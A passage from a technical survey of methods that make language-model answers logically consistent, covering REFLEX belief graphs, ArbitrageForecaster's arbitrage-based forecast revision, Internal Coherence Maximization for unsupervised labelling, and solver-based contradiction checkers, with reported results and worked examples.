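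Kassner and colleagues also examined 50 EntailmentBank questions that REFLEX answered incorrectly. In about 30% of them, the graph lacked a necessary rule. In one example, REFLEX had to choose whether a human cannot survive losing the liver, a lung or a kidney. It chose the lung because the graph did not include the fact that a person can live with one lung. Without that fact, the solver found no contradiction in the wrong answer.

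Another 30% or so involved false beliefs that the solver failed to correct, and about 10% involved bad rules. Ambiguous statements accounted for roughly 10%, and so did questions with more than one valid answer. (The paper says the categories overlap and add up to more than 100%, but the printed figures add up to 90%.) The sample includes only wrong answers, and the paper doesn't say which of them Entailer had right before the revision.

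The last category partly reflects the scoring. One question asks what could fill a beach ball, and the dataset counts oxygen as correct and water as wrong, though water would work too. When REFLEX accepts two options and one is correct, it gets half a point. Entailer alone always picks the option it is most confident about, so it never gets half a point.

### Two confident false beliefs

In one example, the question is which type of water reservoir could always provide fresh water, and the correct option is mountain glaciers. Entailer correctly rated the answer "river deltas" as false. But it gave high confidence to the false statements that a river delta is a kind of water reservoir and that a water reservoir could always provide fresh water. Together, these statements entail that river deltas are a correct answer.

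Suppose Entailer assigns confidence 0.99 and 0.98 to the premises, 0.99 to the inference, and 0.90 to its denial of the conclusion. Overriding either premise would carry a penalty of 0.91 or 0.84, and breaking the rule would carry a penalty of 0.71. Changing the correct denial carries a penalty of only 0.41, so the solver changes it. As with the sparrow and the penguin, the solver cannot distinguish this bad flip from the good one in the ice example.

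The graph for the same question also included Entailer's belief that glaciers will not always be there, which the solver used to reject the correct option. Kassner and colleagues call that reading of "always" arguably correct.

In *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object that REFLEX and its predecessors treat a model's confidence scores as accurate. They checked a newer model's scores against labelled statements from biographies that GPT-3 had written. Of the true statements, 65% scored 0.9 or more, but so did 32% of the false ones. In an even mix of true and false statements, a statement with a score that high would have a 67% chance of being true. Two independent premises with such scores would both be true less than half the time. Entailer's scores on science facts may well be more reliable, but REFLEX's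 rescaling only balances the penalties against each other and does not turn them into probabilities.

### One model in every role

Entailer writes the premises and evaluates both whether they are true and whether they support the conclusion. An error about reservoirs in the model can therefore affect all three steps. BeliefBank's rules came from people and ConCoRD's from a separate model, so those systems had some chance of detecting errors that the base model would make every time.

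Checking repeatedly with the same model doesn't remove this problem. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026), which is about translating informal statements into formal ones, used a language model to judge whether one candidate translation entails another. All five samples agreed in 86% of these checks. According to the paper, such agreement does not show that the accepted entailments hold, and using a single model for every role gives weak evidence even of consistency.

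An earlier experiment also suggests that Entailer's reasons did little to improve the accuracy of its answers. Tafjord and colleagues had Entailer answer OBQA questions by choosing the option with the best supporting argument, scoring each argument by multiplying Entailer's confidence in the premises and in the inference. Its accuracy was 75.2%, the same as when they asked it directly.

Although accuracy was tied, individual answers changed in both directions. In 51 of the 500 questions, the argument led to a wrong answer where the direct answer was right, so arguments must have corrected about 51 others, assuming the tie and this count come from the same setting. About a third of the 51 failures came from a false belief and almost half from faulty reasoning. In a fifth of them, a premise restated the conclusion, which would look like extra support in a belief graph. Kassner and colleagues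 don't count how many answers REFLEX corrected and how many it made wrong, so whether these changes cancelled out in the same way is unknown.

### The case for better explanations

Kassner and colleagues argue that the benefit of REFLEX is its explanations. After the solver finishes, REFLEX deletes the rules that the solver rejected and takes the answer from the remaining beliefs. A user can follow the remaining rules from simpler statements up to the answer. The researchers call these explanations *faithful*, meaning that they accurately describe how the system as a whole reached its decision. The researchers don't claim that the explanations describe what happens inside Entailer.

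A language model's ordinary explanations come with no such guarantee, because the model may give reasons that played no part in its answer. Before revision, Entailer's premises about ice could not have explained its answer, because they entailed the option it denied.

An explanation from REFLEX can accurately report the reasons behind its answer and still be false. In the river delta example, it would give two false reasons for a false conclusion. A reader who knows that deltas are often salty could spot the mistake, but one who doesn't could be misled. The cleaned-up graph also omits the rules that the solver rejected, so a user who sees only that graph would not know what evidence the system had overridden.

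The researchers did no formal user study to test whether the explanations help anyone. The nearest evidence comes from a study of Entailer, in which Tafjord and colleagues asked six people to compare its one-step arguments with Macaw's explanations for 100 OBQA questions. The judges found that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of Entailer's arguments and 34% of Macaw's, and they preferred Entailer's by 57% to 23%. But the judges worked at the researchers' own institute. They also saw only explanations of correct answers, so the study did not test whether people would notice a wrong answer.

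### Belief graphs with newer models

Entailer was not a strong model even in 2022. Tafjord and colleagues note that much larger models had reached 88% to 91% on OBQA using worked examples. Kassner and colleagues expected REFLEX to reduce inconsistency in newer models too, but they did not test this, and no one seems to have published a test of REFLEX itself on a newer model.

A more capable model may give the solver fewer contradictions to correct. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models updated their confidence more coherently in response to evidence, with a correlation of 0.91 between coherence and the logarithm of model size. But some contradictions would remain, as Yoon and colleagues' negation tests on current models show.

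Several later systems use similar structures. Hou and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3-8B to build trees of related statements and find false claims in generated text. They replaced the solver with a probability calculation that uses labelled examples to estimate how much to trust each confidence score. They report AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random false claim as more suspicious than a random true one. Random guessing scores 50%.

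On science questions, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 75.5% when asked directly and 79.1% with the full method. It scored 70.2% with trees made only of supporting and contradicting premises, the kind closest to REFLEX's. Most of the improvement came from a different step, in which the model answered a question about the claim's key detail and the system compared the answer with the claim.

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, got a similar result with GPT-4o. The model wrote arguments for and against a medical claim and scored each one, and a fixed formula combined the scores. Asking the model directly gave the right answer 85% of the time, compared with 83% for the formula with one level of arguments and 80% with two. When the formula used only the arguments and ignored the model's own confidence in the claim,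 accuracy fell to 74% with one level and 76% with two. So for both GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, relying on the reasons the model wrote was less accurate than using its direct answer.

Freedman and colleagues also cite their method's explanations as an advantage, and add that users can contest them. In one example, a user lowers the score of a fallacious argument from 0.9 to 0.5, and the verdict changes from wrong to right. They haven't yet tested this with people either.

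The newest of these systems, from *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026), estimates whether an AI agent has completed its task. A model splits the claim of success into smaller claims, scores each one and multiplies the scores. No solver revises anything, so the results don't test REFLEX's corrections. On a set of office tasks, the average gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence and its actual success rate fell from 58 percentage points to 24, and AUROC rose from 50% to 67%. The gap also narrowed with the smaller Qwen-3.8 27B, but AUROC on software tasks fell from 66% to 57%.

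King and colleagues also checked whether the smaller claims entailed the larger ones, as REFLEX requires of its premises. On the software tasks, three language models judged the smaller claims sufficient in 92% to 99% of GPT-5.6 Sol's steps and 67% to 82% of Qwen's, depending on the judge. Two of the three judges were the models that had written the claims.

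## ArbitrageForecaster: making probability forecasts agree

Forecasts are usually probabilities rather than yes/no answers, but forecasts for related questions can still conflict. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) presented ArbitrageForecaster, which asks a base model for forecasts on several related questions and replaces them with consistent ones. With GPT-4o-mini as the base model, it removed most of the conflicts it targeted. Accuracy rose slightly when it enforced some relations and fell with others.

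### Rules for probabilities

A relation between two events limits the probabilities that a forecaster can give them. Paleka and colleagues use ten such rules, including these:

- The probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1.
- If one event entails another, it cannot be the more likely of the two.
- "A and B" cannot be more likely than A or than B. It also cannot be less likely than P(A) + P(B) − 1, so if A has a chance of 0.8 and B of 0.7, both together have a chance of at least 0.5.
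- P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × (1 − P(B)). Paleka and colleagues call this rule "expected evidence".

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the second rule with an election. If a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five, at least one of these probabilities is wrong, because every win by at least five points is also a win by at least one.

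### Guaranteed profit as a measure of inconsistency

Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.5. If these are prices, one ticket costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the event happens, and another costs 50 cents and pays $1 if it doesn't. A trader who sells one of each collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever happens. A riskless profit like this is called arbitrage.

At fixed prices the trader could repeat the sale forever, and every inconsistency would be worth an infinite amount. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market whose prices move as the trader trades, with payments set by logarithmic scoring. On each question, the trader earns

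profit = ln(new probability of what happened / old probability of what happened)

The measure of inconsistency is the largest total profit the trader can guarantee across the related questions. The prices after the trader's trades are the revised forecasts.

In the example, the trader moves the event to about 0.55 and its negation to about 0.45.

| Forecast | Profit if the event happens | Profit if it does not |
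|---|---|---|
| Event, 0.60 → 0.55 | −0.086 | +0.117 |
| Negation, 0.50 → 0.45 | +0.096 | −0.106 |
| Total | about 0.01 | about 0.01 |

The figure of 0.55 comes from averaging the model's direct forecast for the event, 0.6, with the probability implied by its forecast for the negation, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Paleka and colleagues' formula averages the two on the log-odds scale, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), which here gives almost the same result as an ordinary average.

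A set of forecasts counts as inconsistent if the guaranteed profit is at least 0.01, about the size of the conflict in this example. By that standard, the reasoning model o1-mini failed on 58% of negation pairs based on questions from forecasting sites. Newer models still break the rule, and the size of the violation depends on how the probability is measured. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the violation for Qwen3.8-27B was 0.293 when measured from the probabilities of its first token and 0.122 when the model wrote out a number.

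### The wrong forecast remains unknown

The calculation uses only the two forecasts, so it does not show which one was wrong. Moving the event's forecast from 0.6 to 0.55 halves the error if the true chance is 0.5, but introduces an error of 0.05 if the true chance is 0.6.

The guaranteed profit is a total over both questions, so it doesn't help here. When the event happens, the revision loses 0.086 on the event and gains 0.096 on the negation, and someone who asked only about the event gets only the loss. ArbitrageForecaster returns only the revised forecast for the original question. Its output can be less accurate than the base model's even though the revision as a whole earns a profit in every outcome.

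### Building the forecaster

Given a question, ArbitrageForecaster has a language model write the related questions, asks the base model about each one separately, and computes the revised forecasts. To enforce several rules, it applies them one after another and gives more weight to a forecast that already incorporates earlier revisions.

One pass of ArbitrageForecaster does not guarantee consistent forecasts. Suppose the base model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of that paraphrase. For the original question, ArbitrageForecaster combines the first two forecasts and gets about 0.55. For the first paraphrase, it combines the second and third and gets about 0.65, so the two answers still differ.

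Paleka and colleagues deal with this by applying the procedure to its own output, which quickly becomes expensive. Enforcing all ten rules once takes 49 model calls per question. Repeating this to four levels takes 49⁴ calls, or almost six million. They estimate that this would cost about $2,500 per question even with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model. They therefore tested ArbitrageForecaster only with GPT-4o-mini and only on the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence rules.

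### Results with GPT-4o-mini

The researchers had two sets of questions whose outcomes became known between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended. One set had 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and the other had 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles.

The table gives the results for the news questions. Violation is the average guaranteed profit. Accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

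| Rule enforced | Violation of that rule, before → after four rounds | Average violation of all ten rules | Brier score after one round | Brier score after four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.204 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| Negation, then paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.188 | 0.202 |
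| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.172 | 0.173 |

(For expected evidence, a round means bringing in a fresh related question, because nesting this rule would produce questions with no clear meaning in probability theory.)

Enforcing a rule always reduced violations of that rule, but it did not reliably reduce violations of the others. Enforcing negation made the forecasts less consistent overall. The share of "A and B" sets that failed the 0.01 standard rose from 20% to 65%.

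Of the ten rules, the five that involve a question of the form "A and B" all got worse when ArbitrageForecaster enforced negation, while the other five improved. Paleka and colleagues don't discuss this pattern, but poor forecasts for "not both" questions could produce it. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.20, "not A" 0.80, "A and B" 0.10, and "not both" 0.50. The first two sum to 1, as negation requires, so A stays at 0.20. The last two sum to only 0.60, so the revision raises "A and B" to 0.25. This breaks the rule that "A and B" can't be more likely than A, which the original forecasts satisfied.

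The effect on accuracy also depended on the rule. One round of the negation rule made the Brier score about 10% worse, while the paraphrase rule improved it by 5% and the expected-evidence rule by 7%. The published tables give no margins of error, and Paleka and colleagues report no reliable improvement.

Negation hurt because the revised forecast averages the direct forecast with the one implied by the negated question, and the implied forecasts must have been considerably worse. The Brier score of an ordinary average of two forecasts is never worse than the mean of their scores. If this roughly holds for averages of log-odds as well, the implied forecasts scored about 0.22 or worse, compared with 0.185 for the direct ones. GPT-5.1 also did worse on negated questions in Yuan and colleagues' tests, scoring 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their negations.

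The gain from paraphrase may have little to do with logic. A paraphrase is the same question in different words, and averaging repeated forecasts removes some random error. Yuan and colleagues improved GPT-5.1's Brier score by 6.6% just by averaging ten runs of each question.

### Consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate

Paleka and colleagues also compared the consistency and accuracy of different forecasters, without revising any forecasts. They used versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and o1, some with chain-of-thought prompting. Forecasters with larger violations tended to have worse Brier scores. The correlation between the Brier score and the profit measure, averaged over all ten rules, was 0.62 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on news questions.

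Consistency with some rules predicted accuracy much better than consistency with others. For the rule that P(A) × P(B if A) must equal P(A and B), the correlations were 0.92 and 0.71. For negation, they were 0.60 and −0.36, so forecasters that were more consistent about negation were, if anything, less accurate on the news questions.

Part of the correlation arises because stronger models are better at both tasks. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test with no forecasting, correlated with the Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. The researchers left out forecasters that scored worse than 0.25, because including them would have unfairly favoured their hypothesis.

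Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found a larger correlation in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They asked 15 models for the chances that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges, and the rankings by consistency and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. But very large differences in consistency went with small differences in accuracy. Guaranteed profits, calculated with a cap on the total stake, differed by a factor of about 100 between the best and worst models, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Andrews and Sarkar also point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent.

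The same link appears within a single model's answers. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven current models short sets of records, such as a source's history of accurate and inaccurate reports. Each model estimated the chance of an event directly, and also estimated the quantities needed to calculate that chance with a rule such as expected evidence. The direct answer tended to have a larger error when it was further from the calculated one, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

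Potash also checked whether the direct or the calculated answer was further from the truth when the two clearly disagreed. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, it was usually the direct answer. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the calculated answer had the larger average error. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but the right correction depends on the model, and a formula that treats all the forecasts alike does not account for this.

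### Does enforcing consistency improve accuracy?

There is a mathematical argument that it should. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, replaces a set of forecasts with the nearest consistent set, measuring distance by the sum of squared changes. This is called projection. It isn't the same formula as ArbitrageForecaster's, but it also turns 0.6 and 0.5 into 0.55 and 0.45. If the relation really holds, then

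squared error after ≤ squared error before − squared distance moved

where error means distance from the true probabilities, summed over the whole set. In the example, the squared distance moved is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. If the event's true chance is 0.6, the original forecasts have a total squared error of 0.01, all from the negation, and the revised ones have 0.005. The total falls, but the forecast for the event has still become worse. The guarantee also disappears if the relation is false.

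Kotawala tested projection on question sets from Paleka and colleagues, using four smaller models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. Revising each model's forecasts separately improved accuracy detectably only in the most inconsistent quarter of the sets. In that quarter, the Brier score fell by 0.040 for pairs of questions and 0.013 for groups of three. These scores, like the inequality, cover every question in the set, so they don't show how much projection improves the forecast for a particular question.

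Yuan and colleagues come closer to testing that. They used GPT-5.1 with web search to forecast 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated forecasting test, and had Claude Opus 4.7 write roughly six related questions for each. They then scored only the forecasts for the original questions.

| Method | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Projection onto consistent forecasts | −2.8% |
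| Asking GPT-5.1 to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% |
| Averaging ten runs of the same question | −6.6% |
| Trained model that reads forecasts and reasoning | −9.3% |
| Trained model that reads forecasts only | −2.7% |

Projection removed every violation and improved accuracy a little. Averaging used ten forecasts per question, compared with about seven for projection, and improved accuracy more than twice as much, but it left many of the inconsistencies. If only accuracy matters, asking the same question again looks like a better use of model calls than asking related ones.

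The trained model is a separate, smaller Qwen model, so GPT-5.1's weights stay the same. The Qwen model learned from past outcomes to revise forecasts, with penalties for inconsistency and for moving far from the originals. Yuan and colleagues argue that it does better than projection because GPT-5.1's reasoning helps it judge which forecast to change. Its performance drops sharply without that reasoning, which supports their explanation.

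But two of their other tests suggest that the relations contributed little to the accuracy gain. When they removed the penalty for inconsistency from training, the improvement was 9.7%. When they gave the model ten runs of the same question instead of the related questions, it was 8.9%. Neither result differs significantly from the full method's 9.3%. The penalty and the related questions did make the forecasts more consistent, since both versions left far more violations than the full method.

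## Internal Coherence Maximization: consistent labels for a dataset

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses consistent answers as training examples for a model, whereas the systems described so far return revised answers to a user. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels every claim in a dataset true or false without using human labels. The method uses a *pretrained* model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant.

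Models trained on ICM's labels did about as well as models trained on the correct labels. Follow-up work in 2026 got most of ICM's gain with much simpler methods and found that one of ICM's constraints relied on the correct labels.

### The score

ICM gives each set of labels a score:

score = α × P − I

P is *mutual predictability*. To calculate it, ICM takes one claim at a time, puts all the other claims and their labels in the prompt, and records the log probability that the model gives to that claim's label. P is the sum of these log probabilities, so it is higher when the labels are easier to predict from one another.

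The term I is the number of label pairs that break a logical constraint. For maths problems, two solutions to one problem cannot both be correct if their final answers differ. For comparisons, two responses cannot each be better than the other. ICM needs no NLI model to find these relations, because they follow from how the dataset is organised.

The number α is usually 50, which makes the logical penalty weak. The formula counts each conflicting pair twice, once in each order, so a conflict subtracts 2 from the score, as much as lowering the probability of a single label by about 4%. Wen and colleagues found that maximising this score still left many contradictions, so they added a step that repairs them.

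### The search

Changing one label changes the prompts for all the others, and therefore their probabilities. A weighted MaxSAT solver requires fixed weights, so ICM instead searches for a good set of labels step by step.

Internal Coherence Maximization starts by giving random labels to about eight claims. When Wen and colleagues started with no labelled claims, the model had too little information about the task and performed close to chance. When they started with a random label on every claim, the search often got stuck with bad labels.

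At each step, the search picks a claim and assigns the label to which the model gives the highest probability, given the existing labels. The claim may already have a label, so the search can correct earlier mistakes. Unlabelled claims that share a constraint with a labelled one are about 100 times as likely to be picked as other claims.

If the new label conflicts with an old one, the repair step tries the consistent combinations of labels for the two claims and picks the one with the highest score. In an example from Wen and colleagues, the set already contains "5 + 5 = 8" labeled true when the search labels "5 + 5 = 10" true. Because the repair step can change the old label, an earlier wrong label doesn't force it to reject a correct new one.

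Finally, the search decides whether to accept the change. It always accepts a change that raises the score. If the score falls, it accepts the change with probability

e^(change in score / T)

where T, the *temperature*, starts at 10 and declines. Accepting some bad changes early on helps the search escape from poor sets of labels. Suppose a new label has a probability of 0.9 and leaves the other labels' probabilities unchanged. It changes the score by 50 × ln 0.9, or −5.3. The search would accept it 59% of the time at the start, but only 5% of the time by the hundredth step. Wen and colleagues sometimes lowered α to 20 or 30 because a large value made the search reject too many labels.

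### Four claims worked by hand

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are automatic checks on a program, and hacking them means passing the checks without doing the work. The four claims can be labeled in 16 ways, but only four satisfy the constraints, which require opposite labels for claims 1 and 2 and for claims 3 and 4. The table shows these four and one useless alternative. The probabilities are invented, and for simplicity all four labels in a row have the same probability.

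| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label | 50 × P | I | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false, true, false, true | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| true, false, true, false | 0.70 | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
| false, true, true, false | 0.40 | −183.3 | 0 | −183.3 |
| true, false, false, true | 0.40 | −183.3 | 0 | −183.3 |
| true, true, true, true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The first four rows are equally consistent logically, even though every label in the second is backwards, but they differ in mutual predictability. If the labels in the prompt rate honesty above lying, the model predicts that other labels will rate correct code above hacked tests. The backwards labels also follow a rule, but it fits the model's concept of harmlessness less well. The next two rows mix the rules, so their labels are hard to predict.

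The last row has the highest score even though both pairs conflict, because "always true" is an easy pattern to continue. The repair step is meant to prevent this, but in the published pseudocode a repair takes effect only if it raises the score, so the step might not always succeed.

### What logic leaves open

Alpaca, one of the datasets, has 2,048 training claims. If they form 1,024 mirrored pairs like those above, the constraints allow 2^1024 sets of labels. Flipping every label in any of these sets produces another set that is just as consistent.

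The maths constraint is weaker still, since it allows every solution to be labelled wrong. Identical labels are also easy to predict from one another, so neither half of the score rules out this outcome. BeliefBank used backward rules to discourage all-false answers, but ICM has nothing similar. Its search probably avoids labelling everything wrong because it starts from a few mixed labels and adds the rest one at a time.

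Mutual predictability can give a perfect score to improbable answers. In an example adapted from *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), with different numbers, 1% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody puts it on only one. Each mayonnaise answer then predicts the other with certainty, so the pair gets a perfect score even though it describes only 1% of people. Qiu and colleagues analyse a related measure that predicts each answer only from the earlier ones. It would penalise this pair because the first mayonnaise answer is improbable.

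### Results

Wen and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model for the maths problems and the 70-billion-parameter one for the rest. The table shows how accurately the models judged new examples after learning from different labels. The first column gives approximate accuracy without any labelled examples.

| Dataset and task | No examples | Dataset's labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
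|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this maths solution correct? | 48 | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA: is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 60 | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Alpaca: which response is more helpful and harmless? | 50 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Blog posts: which did a man write? | 65 | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

Each of Alpaca's training labels came from one person, while its test labels came from a majority vote of four. ICM therefore beat individual annotators, and a panel's labels might have done better. On the blog posts, five human annotators were right only 60% of the time.

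The comparison with human labels also depended on the model. Wen and colleagues first used ICM to train a *reward model*, which scores responses so that another model can learn from the scores. It reached 75.0% accuracy, compared with 72.2% for a reward model trained on Anthropic's human labels. In a later version of the paper, which used the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 examples, human labels produced the better reward model on average.

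### Removing the constraints

In one ablation, Wen and colleagues ran ICM without any logical constraints. Accuracy fell only moderately on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search almost always collapsed, giving every claim the same label. They report that removing the constraints often left the best result unchanged but made results vary more. They conclude that mutual predictability contributes most of the gain and that the constraints mainly prevent collapse.

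Without the logical constraint, the search collapses on Alpaca because it maximises mutual predictability. In a 2026 follow-up, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues gave the model just one Alpaca example with a random label, which brought accuracy within one percentage point of prompting with correct labels. The constraint therefore seems to prevent the collapse on Alpaca, and it adds little information about which response is better.

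### Simpler ways to get the same gain

Shrivastava and colleagues tested several parts of ICM separately. On the three main datasets, prompting with randomly labeled examples closed 53% to 93% of the gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many correctly labeled ones. So more than half of the gain from correctly labeled examples came from showing the model what the task looked like.

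The researchers' best simple method adds logical constraints and repeats the labelling. The model labels some claims, the method corrects those labels to satisfy the constraints, and the corrected claims become examples for labelling the next batch. For a maths problem, the correction step finds the solution that the model rates most likely to be correct. If the model rates that solution more likely true than false, the step labels it and any others with the same final answer true, and the rest false. Two rounds closed 83% to 100% of the gap. When the researchers trained models on the labels, the method closed 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap.

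Logical consistency mattered more here than in the original ablation. On GSM8K and Alpaca, the researchers nearly matched the results of training on correct labels by applying the constraints to the model's first answers and training on the result. In a comment on the forum post *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, another person replicating the work also judged consistency to be a much larger factor. However, the simple method predicts new labels from old ones, which tends to make the labels mutually predictable even though it never calculates P. Its results therefore do not show that mutual predictability is useless.

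The full search also takes a lot of compute. Each step needs a run of the model for every claim labelled so far, so doubling the dataset roughly quadruples the compute. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours on four H200 chips to label 256 claims with ICM, but about 40 minutes to label 1,000 with the repeated prompting.

They also failed to reproduce ICM's results with the official code and the original settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to 46% before the search had labelled all 256 claims. A user without correct labels would not know when to stop the search. Other researchers told them about similar problems, although one of Wen's co-authors had replicated the original findings with separate code.

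Some of the original gains may also be overstated because the starting scores were too low. The original prompts ended with a space, which led Llama to predict a number instead of "True" or "False". On the blog posts, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% accuracy without examples, ten points above the original figure.

### A constraint that used the correct labels

The paper describes the TruthfulQA constraint as "two different answers cannot both be true", but according to Shrivastava and colleagues, ICM used a version that compares the dataset's correct labels. This version requires two answers to a question to get the same label if their correct labels match, and opposite labels if they differ.

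For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that does not host a national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers in the dataset, so the constraint requires the same label for all four. A model that knows London is a capital can then reject Saint Petersburg without knowing anything about it.

ICM therefore used information from human labels to reach 90.9% on TruthfulQA. The leak probably doesn't explain most of that accuracy, which fell only moderately when the researchers removed the constraints. But the leak also made the constraint in the TruthfulQA ablation unusually informative, so removing a constraint without the leak might have lowered accuracy even less.

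### Labels with the same accuracy

Mutual predictability seems to have some value beyond making individual labels more accurate. Wen and colleagues compared ICM's labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were random, and ICM's labels worked substantially better as prompt examples.

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) reports the same result for opinion surveys, where the correct label is a group's most common answer. ICM's labels beat equally accurate but less predictable ones by about eight points on two survey datasets. One likely reason is that ICM's errors follow a pattern, so a model can still learn one rule from the examples, while random errors obscure the rule. Models prompted with ICM's labels also contradicted themselves less than models prompted with the correct labels. When asked separately about two mutually exclusive answers,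 they more often accepted exactly one.

### When ICM fails

ICM can only find a rule that the base model already associates with the task. When Wen and colleagues arbitrarily defined the better poem in each pair as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. The main version also has to fit many examples in one prompt, so it doesn't work with long texts.

ICM's labels can be harmful when the base model is weak. When Mahbub and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3, ICM's examples gave worse results than no examples on three of four datasets. Even with the larger Llama model, ICM did not significantly improve predictions of Nigerian or Russian opinions. For Nigeria, they then added a human label for the question where ICM was least certain and reran the search with that label fixed. One such label in each of four test splits raised accuracy by 33 points to 70%,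 compared with 42% when the labeled questions were chosen at random. These tests used a single random seed, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

A more serious problem arises when the model associates the task with the wrong rule. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this on political statements with separate labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. They tested several methods, including repeated prompting, a substitute for ICM that needs less compute. When they prompted the model to judge accuracy, the labels from repeated prompting matched political leaning more closely than accuracy. Constraints like ICM's would not prevent this, because two contradictory claims from opposing parties get opposite labels whether the model sorts them by truth or by party.

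## Checkers that ask the model to revise its answers

In BeliefBank and ConCoRD, a solver uses numerical weights to choose the revised answers, without asking the base model again. In two systems from 2026, a program finds violations and reports them to the model, which can reread the source text before proposing a revision. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) applies this method to several questions about one set of premises. *CONSISTRE* (Sun, 2026) applies it to facts that a model extracts from documents.

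Both systems made answers more consistent. Their effect on accuracy is less clear, because some of Salla and colleagues' figures conflict with each other and Sun's depend on how complete the answer key is.

### From answers to formulas

In Salla and colleagues' system, the model reads some premises and answers roughly five questions, each about a statement. It answers "entailed" if the premises prove the statement, "contradicted" if they disprove it, and "unknown" if they do neither. The model then translates an "entailed" answer into a logical formula for the statement and a "contradicted" answer into a formula for its negation. An "unknown" answer adds no formula. After each answer, a solver checks whether the premises and all the formulas so far can be true together.

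One example concerns room scheduling. An early question asks whether Meeting A can overlap Meeting B, and a later one asks whether all overlaps respect the capacity of Room 1. The model answers "entailed" to both, although the overlap would exceed the room's capacity. The paper doesn't print the formulas, but in simplified form they would be:

- premise: if A and B overlap, the room is over capacity
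- first answer: A and B overlap
- later answer: the room is not over capacity

These can't all be true, so the solver returns an *unsatisfiable core*, a group of formulas that conflict. If removing any one formula from the core would end the conflict, the core is a minimal unsatisfiable subset. Here the core contains both answers. The model receives the premises, the current question and the conflicting formulas, and proposes a repair. The system accepts the repair only if the solver finds no remaining conflict. The answer about the overlap becomes "unknown", or "contradicted" if the premises rule the overlap out.

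This outcome does not follow from the system's rules. The system tries to change the latest answer first, and it gives priority to the repair that withdraws the fewest earlier answers. Changing the capacity answer to "unknown" would end the conflict without withdrawing any earlier answer, so the system should choose that repair and leave the mistaken answer about the overlap in place.

The model gets two attempts to repair the conflict. If both fail, the system drops the latest formula and changes the corresponding answer to "unknown". Because "unknown" adds no formula, this always ends the conflict, and a model that answered "unknown" to everything would be perfectly consistent.

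### What the check can detect

"Entailed" means that the premises prove a statement, but the formula encodes only that the statement is true. The solver therefore tests whether the statement is compatible with the premises, which is a weaker condition.

| Correct answer | Model's answer | Does it clash with the premises? |
|---|---|---|
| entailed | contradicted | yes |
| contradicted | entailed | yes |
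| entailed or contradicted | unknown | no |
| unknown | entailed or contradicted | no, but it may clash with another answer |

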